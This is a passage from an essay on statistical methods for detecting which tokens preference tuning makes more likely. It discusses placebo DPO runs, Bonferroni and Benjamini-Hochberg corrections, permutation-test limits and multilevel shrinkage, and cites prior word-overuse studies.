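Low power also makes the winner's curse severe. If banning a word truly lowers the score by one point, the experiment could detect the loss at 10% discordance only if it estimated the loss at almost three points.

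### Correlations near zero

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether nine other measurements could predict which bans do harm. These included how common the token is, its divergence from the teacher and the entropy of both models. The largest correlation on either benchmark was 0.071. They concluded that Pillars are unrelated to the uncertain "forking tokens" of reinforcement learning and to the useful training tokens that *TIP (2026)* looks for, where the student is uncertain, or is confident but disagrees with the teacher.

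With 200 token types, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.14. That rules out a strong correlation with the measured losses, but those losses are mostly noise, which pulls correlations towards zero. The observed correlation is approximately the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variance that comes from true effects. Suppose the true effects of the bans have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. True effects then account for only 11% of the variance, and a true correlation of 0.40 would appear as 0.13, which is within the margin of error.

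The choice of token types weakens the correlations further. All 200 ranked high on a score that combines divergence and frequency, so the sample contains few of the rare or low-divergence tokens that would reveal a relationship.

The comparison with *TIP* has another weakness. *TIP* makes a claim about which positions are useful for training, but a ban removes a token type from every position after training has finished. Even if *TIP* is right, its claim could be unrelated to the effect of a ban.

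Studies of individual positions give better evidence on whether high divergence matters. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance (2026)* measured how far the student's and teacher's reasoning moved apart after a token. The median distance was 0.566 after high-loss tokens and 0.361 after random ones, so divergence carries some information. But the correlation between a token's loss and the later distance was only 0.126, and 29% of high-loss tokens were followed by distances typical of low-loss tokens.

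*Dense Supervision but Sparse Guidance* examined programming tasks in which a model with access to extra feedback acted as its own teacher. The position where student and teacher disagreed most fell on comments or other text unrelated to the program's logic in 45% to 71% of cases. The token there was judged to be the main cause of the failure in 1.1% to 8.9% of cases, although these positions could still influence what the model wrote next. Without depending on the ten Pillars, these results support Jiang and colleagues' broader suspicion that much of the divergence between a student and its teacher has little to do with solving the problem.

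## A study design for locating the effect of fine-tuning

Suppose a team wants to know which token types become more likely because of preference tuning, beyond the effect of further training in general. The team starts from an instruction-following model and trains it with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The numbers in this design are invented unless a study is named.

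Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked nearly the same question with one base model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and its tuned version. Both models continued the same 9,853 biomedical abstracts. A chi-square test on the pooled word counts found 814 words that the tuned model used significantly more. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words.

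But the tuned model had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, and it came from only one training run. "Radar" ranked seventh on the list, with an increase of about 2,600%, because several abstracts were about radar and only the tuned model wrote about it. Averaging by prompt would have shown that the increase came from a few texts.

### Declaring the hypotheses

Before measuring anything, the team has to decide what counts as one hypothesis. With 10,000 prompts and 200-token responses, the options differ enormously in the number of tests:

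| One hypothesis per | Tests | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2,000,000 | 0.000000025 |
| Token type | 2,000 | 0.000025 |
| Word class | 10 | 0.005 |
| Region of the response | 3 | 0.017 |

Single positions are a poor choice because they require many tests, and because each position exists in only one response, so a result can't be replicated on a new prompt. Testing regions, such as the opening, would show where training acts but not on which words. Testing a word class, such as apologies, takes few tests but doesn't show which words in the class changed. The team therefore tests token types, along with a separate family of ten word classes that it lists in advance.

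No purely mathematical rule determines which tests should be corrected together. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) describes a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, 0.007, was for an index of how well patients function, and a Bonferroni correction raises it to 0.07. If the researchers had named the index as their main interest beforehand, they would not have needed the correction. If they had given only that variable to another group, that group could have claimed significance from the same data. Researchers can settle which tests to correct together within a study by writing a dated plan, but they need a confirmation study to settle the question for everyone else.

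Some language-model researchers already declare families of comparisons. In *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer*, Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models write better data-analysis code when they spell out their reasoning first. They resampled whole questions to calculate margins of error, because each question appeared under many conditions. None of the 252 main comparisons remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. In a separate family, on switching the models' internal reasoning on or off, 16 of 96 did. Separate families are reasonable for separate research questions, but each one adds its own allowance of false positives, so the plan should also limit the number of families.

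The team then excludes rare token types. If shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats between prompts, the standard error from this variation alone is 0.11 nats for a type that appears in 20 responses and 0.05 nats for one that appears in 100. The team keeps only types that appear in at least 100 responses, which leaves 2,000. The filter uses only these counts, so it does not favour types that seem to have changed.

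A frequency filter can also remove the most interesting words. A minimum of 100 responses corresponds to about 50 uses per million tokens, and none of Juzek and Ward's top 20 words occurred more than 6.1 times per million words in the base model's text. If the starting model wrote all the reference text, the filter would exclude all 20.

The team therefore trains two extra models, one real and one placebo. Each writes half the reference text and is used for nothing else. Text from the real run alone would favour the words that preference tuning promotes. In an equal mixture of Juzek and Ward's two sets of texts, "firstly", "secondly" and "underscore" would pass the filter. The team can test rarer words together as a class. One suitable class is the 32 supposedly overused words, such as "delve" and "intricate", that Juzek and Ward compiled from earlier studies. They found 28 of these words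 on their own list.

### The smallest shift that matters

The team sets the minimum effect at 0.20 nats, which multiplies a token's probability by 1.22. A word that opens 10% of responses would then open 12.2%, or 22 more in every thousand. The team considers a change of this size worth knowing about because the opening influences everything after it. A smaller shift would change the openings of fewer responses than that, even for such a common word.

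A study should set in advance the minimum improvement it will count as success. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained models to reason in Greek, registered their targets before starting reinforcement learning. One target was for how often the model obeyed an explicit request to think in English. Obedience rose by 9.1 percentage points, a real gain that fell short of the target. Without the target, they could have presented this result as a plain success.

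### Five real runs and five placebo runs

The team trains five models on the real preferences and five placebo models on data in which it has swapped the preferred and rejected answers for a random half of the pairs. Each of the ten runs has its own seed and its own sample of pairs from a larger pool.

Before looking at any tokens, the team checks that the real runs have learned the preferences and the placebos have not. Altaf's two DPO runs chose the better answer in 65% and 74% of about 190 held-out pairs, so the strength of learning may vary between runs. The team also checks that the weights have changed. In Altaf's first attempts, which stored the weights in 16-bit format, rounding left 77–98% of them unchanged.

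Five runs per group are enough when the effect is large. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) trained GPT-2 five times on text designed to strengthen a grammatical preference and five times on control text. The preference moved by 0.73 on average in the first group, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and by 0.03 in the control group.

However, the noise depends on the recipe. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences on three models with three seeds each. One score's variation between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076. DPO generally reduced this variation, but the range is sixfold, so a team should measure its own noise instead of using another study's figure.

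For each token type, the team averages the log-probability difference from the starting model within each response, then across responses. This leaves one number per run. For "However", the ten numbers might be:

| | Shift in each run, nats | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Real runs | 0.62, 0.70, 0.55, 0.66, 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Placebo runs | 0.20, 0.14, 0.25, 0.18, 0.23 | 0.20 |

With τ for the minimum effect and $s$ for the pooled standard deviation between runs, here 0.057, the test is

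$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{real}} - \bar{x}_{\text{placebo}} - \tau}{s\sqrt{1/5 + 1/5}} = \frac{0.65 - 0.20 - 0.20}{0.036} = 7.0$$

With 8 degrees of freedom, the one-sided p-value is 0.00006. The team calculates a p-value this way for each of the 2,000 types and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 5%.

The degrees of freedom matter a great deal when there are few runs. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, compared 19 changes to language model design with a baseline they trained three times. They divided each difference by the standard deviation of the three baseline runs and treated that estimate as exact. Two improvements survived a Bonferroni correction.

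The two p-values are 0.06 and 0.11 before any correction if the calculation accounts for the uncertainty in an average and a standard deviation estimated from three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained the stronger of the two designs three times, which gave a p-value of 0.0053, but multiplying by 19 to correct for the number of candidates raises it to 0.10. Their three largest failures would still be significant. They were right to measure the seed noise, but three runs are too few to establish small gains among 19 candidates.

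### Ten runs allow only 252 relabellings

The t-test assumes that shifts are normally distributed across runs, and five runs per group are too few to check this. A permutation test avoids the assumption. The team subtracts 0.20 from every real run's shift, assigns the labels "real" and "placebo" to the ten runs in every possible way, and counts how often the difference between groups is at least as large as it is with the original labels.

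For "However", the lowest real shift is still 0.35 after the subtraction, above the highest placebo shift of 0.25. No other labelling gives such a large difference. But there are only

$$\binom{10}{5} = 252$$

ways to label ten runs, so the p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. It would be the same if the real shifts were a hundred times larger. Bonferroni needs 0.000025 for 2,000 types, so no token type could ever pass.

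Gene expression researchers had the same difficulty with small experiments. *A gene selection method for GeneChip array data with small sample sizes* describes permutation p-values as highly discrete when there are few samples, and *Nonparametric tests for differential gene expression and interaction effects* notes that this affects the Bonferroni correction most. It also affects the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. With a minimum p-value of 1/252, no token type would be significant under that procedure unless at least 159 of the 2,000 types reached the minimum. About eight would reach it by chance alone, which is 5% of 159.

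One remedy is to train more models:

| Runs per group | Relabellings | Smallest one-sided p-value | Most tests Bonferroni allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.0011 | 46 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.00029 | 171 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.000078 | 643 |
| 9 | 48,620 | 0.000021 | 2,431 |

Even with nine runs per group, a token type would pass Bonferroni for 2,000 tests only if every real run exceeded every placebo run after the subtraction. A single placebo run above a real one would raise the p-value to at least 2/48,620 (about 0.00004), above the limit. Another remedy is to test fewer hypotheses. Five runs per group are enough for up to 12 tests, which covers the family of ten word classes.

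Pairing the runs raises the smallest p-value that a permutation test can reach. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) repeated DPO with five seeds and calculated the gain within each seed, which removes variation shared by the two models being compared. A study that paired each real run with a placebo in this way could swap labels only within pairs. With five pairs, that would leave 2⁵ = 32 arrangements and a smallest p-value of 0.03. Pairing can still help a t-test because it removes the shared variation.

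The third remedy is to use the other token types to help estimate the variance, for example with the moderated variance from gene expression studies. If the typical standard deviation between runs is 0.08 nats and counts as 4 extra degrees of freedom, the standard deviation for "However" rises to 0.065 and $t$ falls to 6.0. The p-value still halves, to 0.00003, because there are now 12 degrees of freedom. That is slightly above the Bonferroni limit, but it passes Benjamini-Hochberg if at least one other type has a p-value of 0.00005 or less.

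The other way is to pool the permutation results. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes* first sets aside genes with a p-value below 0.1, then shuffles the labels for the remaining genes and combines their results into one null distribution. For 2,000 token types, this could give up to 504,000 values instead of 252. Pooling assumes that every type has the same null distribution, and *Gene set enrichment analysis for non-monotone association and multiple experimental categories* warns that such an assumption does not always hold. For example, words that open a response may vary between runs differently from words in the middle. All the values also come from the same ten models, so pooling makes the p-values finer without adding training runs.

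The moderated t-test is the most practical choice for the main analysis, with the permutation test on word classes as a check that needs fewer assumptions. If about 100 types pass Benjamini-Hochberg, the p-value limit is near 0.0025. With a standard deviation of 0.08 nats between runs, a type then needs an estimated shift of about 0.37 nats beyond the placebos to pass, which is a 45% increase in probability. The study will miss many smaller shifts that still exceed the 0.20-nat minimum.

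A pilot can help the team estimate how many runs it needs before it pays for all of them. *A simple method for assessing sample sizes in microarray experiments* (Tibshirani, 2006) uses permutation results from a pilot to estimate, for a given effect size and various sample sizes, how many of the genes called significant would be false positives and how many real ones would be missed.

### Confirming the top 100

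The team takes the 100 significant token types with the largest shifts and measures them again, first on 10,000 new prompts with the same ten models. This removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from the prompts. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) similarly looked for differences between pairs of models on 1,000 prompts and checked them on 500 others.

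Testing on new prompts of the same kind will miss any behavior that such prompts never elicit. One of Kempf and colleagues' models had learned to assume that its user was female. Neither of the two methods they compared found this, because few of the prompts called for a response that would show it.

The second confirmation uses another developer's model, with five new real runs and five new placebo runs on the same preference data. The tokenizers will differ, so the team matches whole words instead of tokens and sets the matching rule before seeing the new results. For 100 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/100, or 0.0005. A permutation test with five runs per group cannot produce a p-value that low either, so the team needs seven runs per group or the moderated t-test.

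A real effect can easily fail the confirmation test. With the same noise as before, a type with a true shift of 0.45 nats beyond the placebos has about a 70% chance of passing the test against the 0.20 minimum. At 0.35 nats, the chance is about 17%, compared with about 98% in a test against zero at the same limit of 0.0005. The team should report both tests, because a type that passes only the test against zero has replicated in direction but not clearly in size.

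Replicating the shift in a second model family supports a claim about this preference data and training method, but doesn't show that all tuned models share the shift. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) found similar word preferences across several OpenAI models, but GPT-5 no longer overused most of the typical words. When GPT-5 revised scientific abstracts, the odds of "delve" were about 0.7 times those in human writing.

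Results can depend on model size as well as model family. When Zhao and colleagues went from 1.2 billion to 3 billion parameters, the most promising designs still beat the baseline, but their order changed, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between the two sizes. One of the two designs that had survived correction failed to train at the larger size with all three seeds.

### Intervening on the confirmed words

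Suppose 60 token types pass both confirmations. The team now has good evidence that preference tuning makes these tokens more likely, but not that the tokens make the answers better. To test that, it has to change the words and measure the result, as in the swap experiments on reasoning models.

The team adds each confirmed type's measured shift to that type's score in the starting model and asks people to compare the new answers with the old ones. As a control, it applies the same 60 shifts to equally common types that showed no effect. If shifting the confirmed types raises the share of comparisons won and shifting the control types does not, the confirmed types themselves contribute to the preference. The team also subtracts the shifts from a real run's scores to test whether that lowers the share.

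Juzek and Ward ran a related experiment with people. Participants compared two versions of each of 30 scientific abstracts, one with many words from the list of 814 and one with few. In 4,039 ratings, they preferred the version with many 52.4% of the time (p < 0.01). The test behind that p-value assumes the ratings are independent, but each person rated several pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings.

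Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for this grouping, and report a z-score of 33 for the average preference of 0.524. But that z-score is for the difference from zero, and participants with no preference would average 0.5. The model's standard error is about 0.016, so 0.524 is 1.5 standard errors above 0.5 (p = 0.13). The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether people prefer these words. Detecting an effect this small with 80% probability would take about 3.4 times as much data, or roughly 100 pairs of abstracts with proportionally more participants.

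### Costs, and what released models allow

Training is feasible for small models. Altaf's DPO runs on a model with half a billion parameters took 3.6 to 8.6 hours each on one graphics card with 6 GB of memory. Twelve such runs, including the two for the models that generate the reference text, would take two to four days. Scoring the text takes far less time, because each model only has to process it.

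Limited compute is a good reason to skip repeated pretraining, but not repeated preference tuning. Tuning a model with 8 billion parameters takes roughly eight operations per parameter per token, so a run on 10 million tokens needs 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 27 minutes on a data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second. Twelve runs take about 5 GPU-hours in theory, or about 21 if real software takes four times as long, and the second model family doubles the total. By comparison, a single pretraining run of Zhao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter model took 16 hours on eight accelerators, or 128 accelerator-hours.

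Researchers who only have access to released models can still study a narrower question, the effect of preference tuning. Some teams, including the developers of OLMo 2, publish checkpoints from before and after this stage. Comparing them isolates its effect, which comparing a base model with a chat model does not. The difference between the checkpoints can be tiny, though. Altaf found that preference tuning left 39% of the stored weights of OLMo 2 1B unchanged.

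Pairs of checkpoints from five developers would provide five independent replications. If a word became more likely in all five, a sign test would give a p-value of 1/32, which is low enough when testing one hypothesis but not when testing 2,000. Without placebos, the shift could still be an effect of any further training.

If a developer publishes several late checkpoints from one run, they can partly substitute for repeated runs. *Signal and Noise* trained ten models that differed in their random starting weights and ten that differed in data order. Across benchmarks, the variation between late checkpoints accounted for 82% of the differences in noise from starting weights and 86% of the differences in noise from data order. Token shifts may behave differently from benchmark scores.

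Simple counts are often the most convincing evidence about a released model. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and their methods suggested that the newer one used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer version's responses and 0.7% of the older version's. They also ranked tokens by KL divergence, which mostly picked out formatting.

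### The case for not correcting at all

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that researchers should not correct their p-values for the number of comparisons they make. Correction prevents some false positives but hides real effects, and he thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also rejected what he saw as the basis of correction, a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for everything observed. Frane replies that the Bonferroni correction does not depend on this hypothesis, because it limits the risk of a false positive even when only some of the null hypotheses are true.

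Rothman's argument is partly persuasive for token studies, where checking a false lead can take little work. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 types truly exceed the minimum effect and the test finds them all. Without correction, up to about 98 of the other 1,950 would also have p-values below 0.05. With 98, about a third of the 148 leads would be right. The team could then test all 148 in the second model family, using a corrected threshold of 0.05/148.

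New prompts alone would not be enough, because a word that rose by chance in the five real runs would still be high on them. Pawitan and Sjölander consider correction most useful when there are many leads, as there are with tokens.

As a compromise for exploratory work, they also suggest estimating how many results on a list are real without deciding which ones. If 40 of 2,000 types have p-values below 0.005, chance accounts for at most about 10 of them, so around 30 are probably real. Researchers who publish an uncorrected list should at least include this estimate.

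### Shrinking the estimates instead

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, propose changing the estimates instead of the p-values. A multilevel model treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the average, most strongly where the data are poor. If $y$ is the estimate for one token type, σ its standard error, and μ and $\sigma_\theta$ the mean and standard deviation of true shifts across types, the new estimate is

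$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\mu/\sigma_\theta^2 + y/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_\theta^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Suppose true shifts beyond the placebos average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.15 nats:

| | "radar" (rare) | "However" (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated shift | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Standard error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Weight on the token's own data | 12% | 90% |
| Shrunken estimate | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.14 | 0.05 |
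| Probability that the true shift exceeds 0.20 | 26% | over 99.9% |

The shift for "Radar" was twice as large as the shift for "However" before shrinkage and about a quarter as large afterwards. Because the model doesn't exclude rare words, it is suitable for the words that the frequency filter removes.

Gelman and colleagues tested the multilevel model in simulations based on a study of test coaching in eight schools. When the true effects differed little, separate estimates produced at least one significant difference between schools in 47% of simulations, compared with 5% for the model. Only 63% of the significant differences from separate estimates had the right sign, compared with 89% from the model. The model is not always more cautious than other methods when true differences are large. For average mathematics scores in US states, it supported more claims than a false discovery rate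 correction did.

Gelman and colleagues concede that controlling the false discovery rate may make particular sense in fields like genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero. Token studies also involve thousands of tests, but few of their effects are truly zero. A team can use Benjamini-Hochberg to choose which effects to list and shrinkage to estimate their sizes.

*Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that shrinkage works only if the assumed distribution of effects and the model of the data are both correct. If most token types hardly move and a few move a lot, a normal distribution shrinks the large effects too much. A rare word with an estimate of 2.0 nats and a standard error of 0.40 would shrink to 0.25 nats. A distribution with heavier tails would preserve more of the estimate. The standard errors must also include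 the variation between training runs, or the model will treat effects peculiar to one run as precisely estimated.

Two years after the multilevel paper, Gelman (2014) wrote in *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper* that he now spent much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons, because researchers who run only one test may still have chosen it after looking at the data. A multilevel model can shrink 2,000 estimates, but it cannot correct for a divergence measure, cutoff or reference text that the team picked because the results looked better. The team therefore has to fix those choices in advance, whichever method it uses.
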